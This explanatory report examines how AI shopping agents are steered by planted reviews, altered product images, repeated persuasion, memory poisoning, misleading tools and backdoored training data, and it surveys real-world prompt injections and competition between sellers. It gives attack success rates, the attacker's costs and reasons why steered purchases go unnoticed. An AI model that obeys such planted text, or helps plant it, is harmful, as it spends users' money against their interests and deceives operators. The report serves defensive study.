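Suppose an attacker plants a review that recommends a rival coffee machine. If the agent ignores the review and buys the right machine, this is called *robust behaviour*. If the review confuses the agent so much that it buys nothing, the attacker gains no sale but the user still loses out, which is called *misaligned disruption*. In *compounded failure*, the attack succeeds and the user's task also goes wrong. In *stealthy parasitism*, the attack succeeds but the user's task still completes normally.

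Agents sometimes fail without any attack, so Wang and colleagues reran 60 of the cases with the planted text removed. Attacks raised the share of disrupted tasks by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the combination.

### Who the attacks harmed

The next table groups the planted-review results by victim. The first figure in each pair is for NanoBrowser and the second is for BrowserUse.

| Victim | Harms tested | Attack succeeded | Task disrupted |
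|---|---|---|---|
| User | Publishing order or payment data; publishing personal details; buying the attacker's product; altering the order | 50%, 50% | 19%, 19% |
| Seller | Biased product assessments; false ratings; cancelled purchases; repeated orders | 60%, 57% | 35%, 39% |
| Platform | Obeying fake official notices; acting without authorisation; skipping normal steps; looping between pages | 48%, 46% | 35%, 35% |

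Attacks on sellers succeeded most often, but they disrupted the task about twice as often as attacks on users. The platform figures are mostly a second count of the same runs. If an agent swaps products because a review imitates an official notice, the run counts as harm to both the user and the platform, whose real notices become less trustworthy. Only the looping attack tested harm to the platform separately.

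Grouping by victim hides large differences between individual harms. The averages below, calculated from the detailed results, combine both agent systems and all the planted-review templates for each goal.

| What the attacker wanted the agent to do | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Give a biased assessment of a product | 100% | 85% |
| Buy the attacker's product instead | 90% | 64% |
| Cancel the purchase | 83% | 76% |
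| Keep moving between product pages | 58% | 53% |
| Change the delivery address or similar details | 27% | 84% |
| Post a low rating | 22% | 60% |
| Place several orders | 17% | 42% |
| Publish order or personal details | 1% | 34% |

GPT-5 almost never published private details, yet it bought the attacker's product more often than Gemini did. This is probably because posting a home address in a review has no place in a shopping task, while changing one's mind after reading a review is normal. So a model that has learned to refuse suspicious actions may still be easy to steer.

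The product-swap attacks also worked when the planted review didn't claim authority. Wang and colleagues used two templates for these attacks, one that presented the review as authoritative guidance and another that only claimed the attacker's product was better. Averaged over the four combinations, the first succeeded in 78% of runs and the second in 76%. A filter that looks for commands or fake official notices could miss the second kind, which reads like an enthusiastic customer's opinion.

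### Why a completed purchase hides the attack

The most important StakeBench result for purchase steering is that attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker was selling the kind of product the user wanted. These attacks succeeded in 71% of runs with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser, compared with 31% and 28% when the product was of another kind. Attacks with goals other than a purchase succeeded in only 6% of BrowserUse runs and 28% of NanoBrowser runs, and they disrupted the user's task much more often.

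The most effective attack, steering the agent to a similar product, also has the clearest commercial motive, because a seller of coffee machines wants to take sales from other coffee machines. It is also the hardest to notice. A user would complain at once about an unrelated product, but if the agent orders a different coffee machine, the user sees a suitable product, a plausible total and a confirmation that the task is done. An operator that monitors failed tasks sees nothing unusual either.

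With BrowserUse on GPT-5, the review posing as authoritative guidance succeeded in all 36 runs (three in each of 12 product categories) and disrupted none of them, so every run counted as stealthy parasitism.

That outcome depends partly on how the researchers defined a completed task. Some users' requests allowed the agent to buy a different product if reviews recommended one, so the judge counted a swap as a completed purchase. Someone who had asked for one exact model would call it a failure. The swap is still steering under the definition used here, because users who let the agent consider other customers' opinions had not agreed to let it obey a seller posing as a customer.

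Wang and colleagues also tested how much this freedom mattered. With the full request, one product-swap attack succeeded in 78% of runs. Success fell to 66% when they removed the user's permission to complete the purchase with saved details, and to 61% when they removed the part about being in a hurry. Narrower requests helped, but the attack still succeeded in most runs.

A seller could profit by planting instructions in a review on a rival's page. Suppose agents would have bought the rival's machine in 1,000 sessions, and the review diverts 71% of those sales to the seller. At the $10 margin used earlier, the 710 extra sales are worth $7,100 before returns. The seller may have to buy one of the rival's machines to post the review. This rough estimate is high for newer models, which resist planted instructions better, and it assumes that every agent opens the review.

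Text planted in a review can only affect an agent that reaches it. In a test with BrowserUse, a product-swap attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs that began at the shop's front page and 97.2% of those that began at the planted text. The researchers attributed the difference to agents that failed before they got to the review. Agents that are better at navigating shops will therefore encounter more planted text, which could offset some of the benefit of resisting it better.

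Malicious reviews were sometimes less effective when their star rating didn't match their text. When Wang and colleagues attached a high rating to a review meant to make the agent cancel a purchase, the attack's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 56% to 19%. Gemini cancelled in 86% of runs either way. Such mismatches offer little lasting protection, because the attacker chooses the rating and can make it match the text.

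### False claims inside a product picture

An agent that works from screenshots also reads words and badges inside product pictures. Wang and colleagues tested this with Diet Pepsi in packs of 8, 12 and 15 cans. They asked BrowserUse, running on GPT-5, to choose the best option. In 30 runs with the original pictures, it chose the 15-pack 10% of the time and the 12-pack 70%. They then added false best-seller badges and other promotional claims to the picture of the 15-pack, leaving the page's text unchanged. With the altered picture, the agent chose the 15-pack 77% of the time and the 12-pack 20%.

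A fake badge in a product picture is a false cue rather than a hidden instruction, but it can get past a filter that reads only the listing's text. Sellers supply their own pictures, so they need no special access to add one. A person looking at the page could see the badge, but a user who only approves the final order would not.

A low star rating greatly reduced the effect. With ratings on the page and the altered picture, the agent chose the 15-pack in seven of 30 runs (23%), compared with three in the original test, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers didn't test the original pictures with ratings on the page. The experiment therefore shows that pictures can steer an agent when it has little other information, but it doesn't show how much they add when customers have rated the product poorly.

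### Repeated persuasion towards dearer goods

An attacker can also spread the influence over several pages. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentLAB* using WebShop, a simulated shop that researchers often use to test agents. They instructed the agent to prefer cheaper products that met the user's requirements. They then inserted text into search results and product descriptions to make it give more weight to quality, brand or premium features. Some insertions were written as updated preferences from the user, and others cited purchasing rules or openly contradicted the instruction to save money. One AI model planned the approach, another wrote the insertions, and a third judged whether the agent's objective had changed.

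In one example, a user wanted a quick-drying men's T-shirt in a particular colour and size for less than $70. Without insertions, the agent bought one for $13.71, the lowest price it had seen. With three insertions in the search results and four on a product page, it bought a "Pro" version for $49.99. This was 3.6 times as much but still under the limit, so the purchase would have passed a budget check. At the 15% commission used earlier, the platform's income from the sale would rise from about $2.06 to $7.50.

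The attack succeeded in 92.2% of cases with Qwen-3, 79.2% with GPT-4o, 73.7% with GPT-5.1 and 67.4% with Llama-3.1, but only 15.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-4o but was only slightly more resistant, so a newer model from the same company isn't necessarily much safer.

These attacks seem to work partly because the user's instruction loses influence as other text accumulates. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the user's request at every step, the attack success rate against GPT-5.1 fell from 73.7% to 31.0%. A program trained to detect malicious instructions reduced it to 7.8%, which suggests that much of the inserted text resembled instructions more than ordinary sales copy.

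This attacker had more access than the one in StakeBench. A seller can't normally add text to every search result, though one with many listings could do something similar, and a platform could do it easily. The platform would also earn a higher commission when the agent chose an expensive T-shirt, no matter which seller it came from.

### How an attack outlasts the visit

Some attacks that persist after a task ends require only the ability to put text on a page, while others require control over how a developer trains the model.

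| What the attacker changes | Access the attacker needs | What ends the effect |
|---|---|---|
| A page the agent reads | An account that can post reviews or list products | The task finishes, or the platform removes the text |
| One user's stored memory | A page, email or document that the agent reads and may save from | The user or operator deletes the entry |
| Memory shared by many users | An ordinary account on the same service | The operator deletes the entry |
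| A connected tool | Control of a tool that the user or operator has chosen to connect | The user or operator disconnects it |
| The model, through its training data | A way to add examples to that data | The operator retrains or replaces the model |
| The model, directly | Control of its training, or a model that other developers will download | The operator retrains or replaces the model |

### Memory poisoning

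An assistant with memory saves facts from one session and retrieves the relevant ones in later sessions. In the notation introduced earlier, the retrieved memories, *m*, join the history beside the user's request:

*h*ₜ = {*x*, *m*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ}.

*Memory poisoning* means planting a false preference or instruction in *m*. For example, an assistant might remember that a user is loyal to one coffee brand when the user never expressed an opinion about coffee. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), which studies bias planted through social media posts, reports that agents receive memory as trusted context and that the effect lasts as long as the memory does. Unlike planted page text, which has to compete with the user's request, a planted memory appears to be the user's own preference.

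The attacker has to get the assistant to save the text, and the attack then depends on a later request retrieving it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) divides the ways of getting text saved into six classes. In the simplest, a web page, email or tool output contains a direct instruction to save something. In another, the instruction takes effect when the user gives a common reply such as "yes". For example, the assistant might summarise a document and ask the user an innocent question, then treat the answer as permission to save the attacker's entry, even though the user did not agree to that.

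The planted fact may have no effect at first. *MEMORY Wins All* describes an earlier attack, Hidden in Memory, in which a document or web page made an assistant store an invented fact about the user that resurfaced later. By then the user may have forgotten the page, and nothing in the shop would explain the odd recommendation. Microsoft has found real attempts to plant such memories.

Agents that resist planted page text may still be vulnerable to planted memories. In a separate part of AgentLAB, Jiang and colleagues hid false preferences in emails, computer code and product descriptions, and a memory system saved them. The agents later received risky requests that they would normally refuse but that the false preferences seemed to justify. The attack succeeded in 67.3% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash and 38.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two models that had best resisted the shopping attack.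 The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, and the memory test did not measure purchases, but the results give operators a reason to test memory separately.

Web agents can also store screenshots in memory. *MemVenom* (2026) explains that to attack this memory, the agent must be made to reliably recall the poisoned item, and the item must then outweigh everything else when the agent chooses its next action. For a shopping agent, this would mean recalling an altered product page and then clicking "buy" because of it.

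On some services, several users' agents share one memory, so one customer can poison another's results. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which the attacker asks the agent carefully worded questions and the agent stores misleading records while answering them. The attacker needs no direct access to the memory. The records entered memory in 98.2% of attempts, and the full attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average.

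Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowMerge*, attacked a more structured kind of memory, which stores facts as links between things. Suppose it contains the fact that a certain coffee machine's pump lasts two years. The attacker sends an ordinary message stating that the same pump lasts ten. To have any effect, the message has to pass through three stages:

1. The memory system must extract the claim as a fact.
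2. It must attach the fact to the right machine and to the same property, pump life.
3. It must retrieve the fact when another user asks about that machine.

The system retrieves the false fact along with the true one, and the model has to choose between them with no sign that a stranger supplied one. Luo and colleagues tested the attack on medical questions, WebShop and tasks involving tools. It succeeded 93.8% of the time on average, 50.3 percentage points more than the best alternative. The attacker needs an account on a service with shared memory, which a shop's own assistant might have. Keeping each user's memory separate would block the attack.

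Memory poisoning is most profitable for goods that people buy repeatedly. If planted text raises the chance that an agent picks a seller's coffee pods by 20 percentage points, the seller gains an average of 0.2 sales per user from one visit, but 2.4 if the text stays in memory through a year of monthly orders. People buy coffee machines less often, so a seller of machines would gain more by planting a preference for a brand that also makes kettles and toasters.

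### Misleading tools

An agent chooses among outside tools partly by reading the descriptions their makers write. A dishonest maker can therefore steer the agent by writing a description that gets the tool chosen, and then by returning biased results. A price tracker, for example, might leave out every shop that doesn't pay it an affiliate fee. Even if every price it returned were correct, the agent would be comparing an incomplete set of shops.

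*MPMA* (2025) applies preference manipulation to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already described a broader category, functional manipulation, in which attackers exploit an agent's tools and interfaces to steal data or run malicious code. Neither paper measures how much a misleading tool changes what shoppers buy, so the size of this risk is less certain than that of planted reviews.

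The tool maker has to persuade someone to connect the tool, which is harder than posting a review. Once it is connected, the maker can influence every task that uses it, in any shop. The maker can also change the tool's results later, so checking the tool only when it is connected offers limited protection.

### Backdoored shopping agents

A *backdoor* is behaviour hidden in a model during training that appears only when a trigger is present. An agent with a backdoor shops normally until it encounters the trigger, which could be a product listing or an ordinary word in the user's request.

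Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, made a shopping agent favour Adidas by adding examples of biased shopping to its training data. The agent used Llama 2, an open-weight model that is now several generations old. In one version, it was trained to add "Adidas" to its first search when asked for sneakers. It did so in 37% of tests with five biased examples, 73% with 20 and 100% with 50. In another version, it was trained to search normally but choose Adidas if the brand appeared in the results. With 50 biased examples, it did so in 78% of tests, compared with 9% for the unaltered model.

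The sneaker version of the attack is commercially useful because its trigger is a request for sneakers, which millions of people might make. Older backdoors often relied on an odd phrase that only the attacker knew. The altered agent still completed 94% of the sneaker shopping tasks, compared with 86% for the original, but its average score for meeting the user's requirements fell from 65 to 48. As with the swapped products in StakeBench, the completion rate alone would not show this loss.

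*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses a product listed in the shop as the trigger. The altered agents bought a target product in 94.4% to 100% of tests when the trigger was present, and never when it was absent. The attacker would release the model publicly, wait for other developers to build shopping agents on it, and then list the trigger product. Half of the training examples in the main experiments were poisoned, so this method suits an attacker who controls the training rather than one who can add only a few examples.

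Yang and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can change which tool an agent uses while leaving its answer correct. They trained an agent to choose a particular translation service. The user would receive a normal translation and have no reason to question the choice. A shopping agent could favour one price tracker or checkout service in the same way.

More recent attacks need less effort or are better hidden. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) includes a program that searches WebShop for a target, such as a product of a given brand or one costing over $1,000, and extracts keywords unique to it. The backdoor even made agents more robust, so a developer testing one could mistake it for an improved model. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) uses an AI agent to invent triggers that blend into ordinary requests, and lists biased marketing among the real-world risks. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026)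 studies a malicious model builder with full access, who can plant a bias with the same training methods as honest developers.

An attacker can compromise a shopping agent with very few poisoned training examples. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent, Qwen3-4B, on 200 normal WebShop sessions and two poisoned ones. In the poisoned sessions, a request for sneakers led straight to a $690 pair by Golden Goose, whatever size, colour or budget the user had specified. When the researchers picked the two poisoned sessions at random from a pool of 200, the attack succeeded in 8.5% of tests on average, and more than half of the pairs of sessions had no effect. The best pair they selected succeeded in 91% of tests.

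There are 19,900 possible pairs, and each full trial took about 36 minutes on one high-end processor. The researchers tried 750 random pairs, then trained a second model to predict from the text alone which of the others would work. The 750 trials took about 450 processor-hours, or roughly $450 to $900 at the cloud prices the paper assumes for another experiment. An attacker who earned $200 on each pair of sneakers would recover that in about three to five sales.

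This is harder in practice than the cost suggests. The attacker needs a way to place examples in the training data and a similar model to practise on. A commercial operator probably trains on far more than 200 sessions, so two examples may have less effect. The 91% also includes every test in which the words "Golden Goose" appeared in the conversation, a looser standard than a completed purchase. A user with an $80 budget would notice a $690 total when asked to approve it. A backdoor that chose a $92 coffee machine over a better one at $74 would be much more likely to be approved.

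Attackers can sometimes corrupt an agent's training data without direct access to it. Developers may train a new agent on recordings of an older one at work, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes an attack that exploits this. Text planted on a web page misleads the older agent as it browses, the recording captures the bad behaviour, and the new agent learns it. Someone who can only edit a web page could therefore cause a lasting fault in another company's model by misleading the older agent on a single visit.

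## What has been found outside the laboratory

Most of the success rates so far come from experiments in which researchers wrote the attack, ran the agent and then read the record of what it did. Nobody can observe attacks on the open web that completely. A security company that finds hidden instructions on a page can copy the text, but it usually can't tell whether a shopping agent opened the page or what the agent bought. The evidence for real cases therefore falls into four levels.

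| Level | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | Someone has put manipulative text online | A copy of the page or link |
| Read | An agent has taken in the text | The website's visitor log or the agent's record |
| Obeyed | The agent has done what the text was meant to achieve | The agent's answer or its record of actions |
| Paid | Someone has made money from it | A payment or a buyer's loss |

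### Businesses that write to an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) provides the best documentation of attempts by ordinary companies to steer AI assistants. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies, all of them real businesses and one a seller of security products. The companies spanned more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and recipe websites.

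The companies put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and share links. A click opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Since the assistant receives this text as the user's own message, this is direct prompt injection, and training a model to distrust web pages wouldn't stop it. The technique takes no skill, as Microsoft traced it to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding these buttons to a website.

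This comes close to purchase steering, because the company gains without the user knowing. But most of the prompts that Microsoft quotes are requests for the assistant to cite a website, which brings in readers more directly than buyers. The most aggressive prompts add whole passages of marketing copy to the assistant's memory, such as a list of a sales platform's features.

The evidence shows that links were planted, but not whether they worked on real users' assistants. Microsoft counted the links, and the poisoned memory it shows comes from a demonstration with a fictional website. It also notes that results varied between assistants, and that some attacks reported earlier no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot.

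### How much planted text promotes something

In April 2026 Google published a survey of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers searched for typical injection phrases, had the Gemini model sort the matches and checked the results by hand. They found websites that instructed AI assistants to favour the owner's business, including one long prompt that seemed to come from automated marketing software. Google gave no count of these. It reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but the malicious category covers data theft and destruction, so the figure doesn't show that promotion is growing.

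For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth researcher searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive and added results from two services that scan internet-connected servers. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 2,042 sites. Some injections had several aims, so percentages by aim add up to more than 100%.

| Aim | Injections | Share | Sites |
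|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Improving someone's reputation | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| *Of these, promoting content or a product* | 1,040 | 7% | 35 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

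About 7% of known injections promote content or a product. The share rises to 10% when other forms of reputation-building, such as demands for good reviews or citations, are included. Only 35 of the 2,042 sites (under 2%) promoted content or a product. The number of sites better indicates how many people are trying this, since one owner can repeat a sentence on hundreds of pages.

Site owners had written 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions, the category that would include product reviews. Few known injections on the web therefore resemble the planted reviews that Wang and colleagues tested, though Common Crawl may underrepresent content behind logins or on restricted platforms.

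Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models that were summarising the pages. The models complied in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received plain text complied 8% of the time, and closed-source models such as GPT complied in 0.6% of runs overall. Summaries are easier to protect than purchases, because an instruction to print random numbers looks out of place in a summary, while a product recommendation might not look out of place during a purchase.

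Attacks were also rare on GitHub, where programmers share code and AI agents routinely read text from strangers. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, examined 142.7 million items there and confirmed that 2,281 contained hidden text for AI systems. Only 43 of these were attacks on someone else's agent, while about two-thirds of the 2,281 were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Hidden text addressed to an AI is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

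### Pages that try to make agents pay

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes 12 injections from live websites. Four of them sell or promote something:

- a site that impersonates a betting company and presents itself as the only trusted source
- a page with instructions to subscribe the user to a software service's paid plan
- a page with hidden instructions to buy a pair of running shoes for $45
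- a spa in Costa Rica whose hidden text demands a purely positive write-up and favourable comparisons with rivals

In two others, the attacker asks for money without offering a product, one as a donation and one as a $5,000 transfer. In the remaining six, the attacker tries to delete data, extract contact details, win a job or make the AI produce useless output. These 12 examples were selected, so the four promotional ones don't show how common promotion is. Across all of Unit 42's detections, the three most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content checks (9.5%). No single promotional aim can therefore exceed 9.5%, which fits the counts by Khodayari and colleagues.

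Unit 42 also found a scam advert for "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its page contained 24 hidden attempts to get the advert approved by AI systems that screen adverts before shoppers see them. The scammer could therefore profit even from people who shop without an agent. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed screening system.

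A few months later, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In the first, according to Zscaler, someone built a website with documentation for a fake software library. The site was among the top results when Zscaler searched for the library's documentation. An AI agent that visited it while fixing a programming error would find hidden text claiming that buying a $3 licence key would solve the problem. The site accepted payment by card through Stripe or in cryptocurrency (about 0.0012 ether), then generated a worthless key.

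Zscaler tested the page on 26 models in a sandbox with no real money, using an agent whose payment tool had no spending limit. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent that needs approval for each purchase, as Muse does, would have had to show the user the charge, though a developer in a hurry might well approve $3.

This campaign comes closest to a documented profit, but the payments to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet were all larger than the price of the licence key, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. The page also offered the key to human visitors, so even a matching payment wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

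The second campaign used a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. In hidden text, the attackers presented the copy as the official site and asked AI systems to rank it first. When Zscaler gave the models the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real address, GPT-5.4 trusted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it when the fake was the only page provided.

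Zscaler linked the licence-key site to nine others, whose themes included restaurant bookings, visas and image rights. One of them was the running-shoe page in Unit 42's catalogue, so adding the two companies' cases together would count some attackers twice. The link also suggests that the shoe page was a payment trap, and the betting site was an impersonation. That leaves only two of Unit 42's 12 cases, the spa and the software plan, that plausibly promote something a buyer would receive.

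OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* doesn't change these findings much. It summarises ten live injections found by the research team X-Labs. The attackers aimed to commit financial fraud, destroy data, steal access keys and overload systems.

### Signs that live systems respond

Two small demonstrations go beyond *planted*, though neither was for profit. In *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), a website owner used tiny white text to hide a harmless request for AI agents to visit a particular address and add their own name to it. The owner logged the responses for 11 days in April. Of 48 outside visits to that address, 11 included the code that identified the hidden text. Most of those 11 came from crawlers belonging to OpenAI and the Chinese search company Baidu, and none included a real name.

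The write-up counts these visits as partial obedience, but many can be explained more simply by a program collecting every address on a page without understanding the request. Such a program would leave the name blank or send the unfilled placeholder, as OpenAI's crawler did. Baidu's crawler gave a name, "claude", in one visit, but not the code. The log is good evidence that automated visitors read hidden text, but much weaker evidence that a model obeyed it.

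In a clearer case from 2026, a BBC journalist wrote a blog post falsely claiming to be a champion hot dog eater, and ChatGPT repeated the claim to other users as fact, according to Futurism. A seller could do the same with a made-up award for a coffee machine, and a search for injection phrases would not find it.

### Fake shops that assistants recommend

Some shoppers have lost money to fake shops after asking an AI for help, but the known cases look more like ordinary fraud than purchase steering. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that scammers use AI to make convincing copies of real shops and that AI agents often can't tell the difference. According to its summary, the agents "accidentally" steer shoppers to these sites.

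*AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (Focal News, 2026) describes research by two companies. Spokeo, which compiles data from many sources, had identified 65 fake shops imitating 60 brands as of 15 November. Podqi, which monitors intellectual property infringement, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and other AI tools where to buy particular brands. More than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. Perplexity, for example, described a fake Stüssy clothing shop as the brand's official site.

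Podqi's 18% combines fake shops with sites that infringe a brand's rights or are invalid for some other reason. Podqi also asked the tools for recommendations without having them buy anything, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents buy from scammers. Spokeo's count of 65 shops is the number of copies it found, and doesn't show how many an AI system recommended.

ChatGPT has also recommended fake versions of British shops such as Russell & Bromley. According to TechSpot, a ChatGPT spokesperson said that the sites had since been removed from its search index. This suggests that the assistant found the sites through a web search and treated them as genuine. Futurism cites a suggestion that malicious content in the training data might have "poisoned" the model, which is also possible but a less simple explanation.

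Unlike these shops, the fake DeBank site contained instructions for AI systems that were hidden from human visitors. The builder of a fake shoe shop copies logos and product descriptions to fool anyone who reads them, and would do the same if shopping agents didn't exist. This distinction will become less clear if scammers start to adapt their copies to agents, which tests suggest could be profitable. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models bought an obviously fake offer in 37% of 6,156 test runs, and that only Claude Opus never did. In a test described by ConsumerAffairs (2026), six of nine models recommended an invented company at least 94% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was the only one that consistently left it out because it couldn't verify that the company existed.

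At least one shopper using ChatGPT, a writer for Tom's Guide, lost money to a fake shop. The site looked professional to the writer even in hindsight. Nothing in the writer's account suggests that the scammer had manipulated ChatGPT.

| Case | Highest level in real use | Aimed at AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory links from 31 companies (Microsoft) | Planted | Yes |
| Promotional text on websites (Google; Khodayari and colleagues) | Planted | Yes |
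| Twelve injections and the scam advert (Unit 42) | Planted | Yes |
| $3 licence key and fake DeBank (Zscaler) | Planted | Yes |
| Attacks on GitHub agents (Nakibly and Babo) | Planted | Yes |
| Harmless hidden request (*Prompt Injection Experiment*) | Read, perhaps obeyed | Yes |
| Hot dog champion (Futurism) | Obeyed | Yes |
| Fake Stüssy shop (Focal News) | Obeyed | No sign of it |
| Scammed shopper (Tom's Guide) | Paid | No sign of it |

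None of these cases shows someone deliberately manipulating an AI agent and earning money from the purchase.

### Rare, or unnoticed?

Many of the companies looking for such cases sell protection against them. Unit 42 lists its parent company's products as defences, Zscaler names its own detection system, and Microsoft supplies search queries for customers of its Defender software. Podqi's business is finding infringing sites. Microsoft and Google sell AI assistants, so they also have a reason to play down the risk.

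These interests probably affect the wording more than the facts. The companies publish the addresses or text they found, so others can check them. But Zscaler calls its sandbox results "measurable real-world impact", although the tests involved no real agent or money. Unit 42 rates an instruction to delete a database as critical because of the damage it would do if an agent obeyed it, but doesn't report that any agent did. Khodayari and colleagues, most of whom work at research institutions, describe the effect of the injections they tested as limited.

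One possible explanation for the missing profits is that steering is rare. Injections of any kind appeared on about eight pages per million in Common Crawl, few of them promoted anything, and current models ignored most of them. Attackers also had little to gain, because few people had a shopping agent when the web surveys described here were done. All of the surveys predate the launch of Muse and Dots in September 2026.

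The other reading is that steering happens and nobody notices, since the user receives a suitable product and has no reason to complain. How much the silence proves depends on how often a steered purchase would come to light. If there have been *n* such purchases and each has a probability *d* of being publicly traced to planted text, then

*P*(no confirmed case) ≈ exp(−*nd*).

Suppose attackers have steered 100,000 purchases by AI shopping agents. If one in 10,000 would be traced, the chance of seeing no confirmed case is exp(−10), or about one in 22,000, so the lack of confirmed cases would be strong evidence against steering on that scale. If only one in a million would be traced, the chance is exp(−0.1), or about 90%, and the lack of confirmed cases would be almost no evidence against it.

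Theft is much more likely to be noticed than a fake review that wins a seller a few extra sales of a real coffee machine. People notice an unexplained gift card or a parcel that never arrives, as the Tom's Guide writer did. The lack of confirmed thefts through planted instructions is therefore fairly good evidence that they are uncommon, but it is poor evidence about how often sellers use fake reviews to steer agents.

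The web surveys by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases typical of commands, so they would also have missed a false claim or an invented review written in ordinary language. In StakeBench, such reviews worked about as well as those posing as official guidance. The surveys are good evidence that hidden commands to buy were rare before autumn 2026, but they don't show how common subtler steering was. Measuring that would require records of what agents read before each purchase. Operators may hold such records, but none of these surveys used them.

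## What happens when rival sellers all manipulate the agent

Most experiments on steering let one seller edit a page while every competitor's listing stays the same, so they measure the advantage of being the only attacker. If the attack works, rivals have a reason to copy it, and the advantage may shrink or disappear.

### Early attacks on live AI search

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) showed that text planted on web pages could steer the recommendations of AI search engines in public use. The researchers targeted Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which search the web, read some of the results and write an answer. They put 50 test pages for invented cameras, books and news outlets on their own website and hid instructions to the AI in some of them.

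When two comparable invented cameras competed, Bing recommended the one with planted instructions 2.5 times as often as the other. Without the attack, Bing had always recommended both, so the attacker's camera gained its lead only because Bing recommended the rival less often.

The planted text also made up for the lack of a known brand. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one when they competed with models from companies such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

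The researchers used artificial search queries that told the search engine to look on their website, because new pages rank too low for an ordinary request to find them. This kept invented products out of other people's results, but it didn't test how hard it is to get a page in front of the model. That may be easier than it sounds, since for half of the popular topics the researchers tried, Copilot read at least one page that ranked below tenth place in Bing's own results.

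The researchers also tested an ordinary query that named no website. They added a note to their laboratory's GitHub page, claiming that it was the only reliable source about the laboratory, and then asked about the laboratory. Three models on Perplexity repeated the claim in all 23 runs in which they read the page. This shows that planted text can work in a normal search, though no commercial rival was competing for the answer.

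### Discrediting a rival

Conventional search optimisation offers no clear way to push a competitor's page down. An AI search engine puts all the pages it reads into one prompt, so text on one page can change how the model treats another. Nestaas and colleagues tested this by planting text on an invented news outlet's page. The text promoted a different outlet and told Bing to leave out the rest. This worked at most 25% of the time, most often when Bing read the page with the planted text last. In 80% of the successful attacks, Bing's answer didn't mention that page, so a seller who benefited could plausibly deny any part in the attack.

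Smears also worked when models chose between plugins, which are outside tools that a chatbot can call. The researchers offered GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus several news plugins and changed the description of one. Calling it the best source of news made little difference. Adding extreme claims about misconduct by the other plugins' makers made the models up to 7.2 times as likely to choose the altered plugin, and in some cases raised its selection rate from zero to over 90%. Some of these descriptions worked without telling the model what to choose.

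### When several sellers attack at once

Nestaas and colleagues had Bing and Perplexity choose among four listings and varied how many contained an attack. A seller who wasn't attacking did better by starting, however many rivals were already doing it. But as more sellers attacked, the search engines recommended each of them less often than when nobody did. Claude 3 Opus, running on Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several listings contained attacks.

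This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off when everyone does so than when no one does. The table shows an example with two sellers, using invented numbers for each seller's profit as a share of the whole market's monthly earnings.

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller holds back** | 0.50 | 0.30 |
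| **Seller attacks** | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Each seller earns more by attacking, whether or not its rival attacks. But if both attack, each earns 0.35 instead of the 0.50 it would earn if neither did, and 0.30 of the market disappears because the agent stops making recommendations or shoppers go elsewhere.

That 0.30 loss is the part of the example least certain to apply to shopping agents. Bing could recommend all four products or none, so all four sellers could lose recommendations together. But an agent told to buy one camera will still buy from some seller unless it abandons the task. If it does buy, sellers as a group lose only what they spend on attacking each other.

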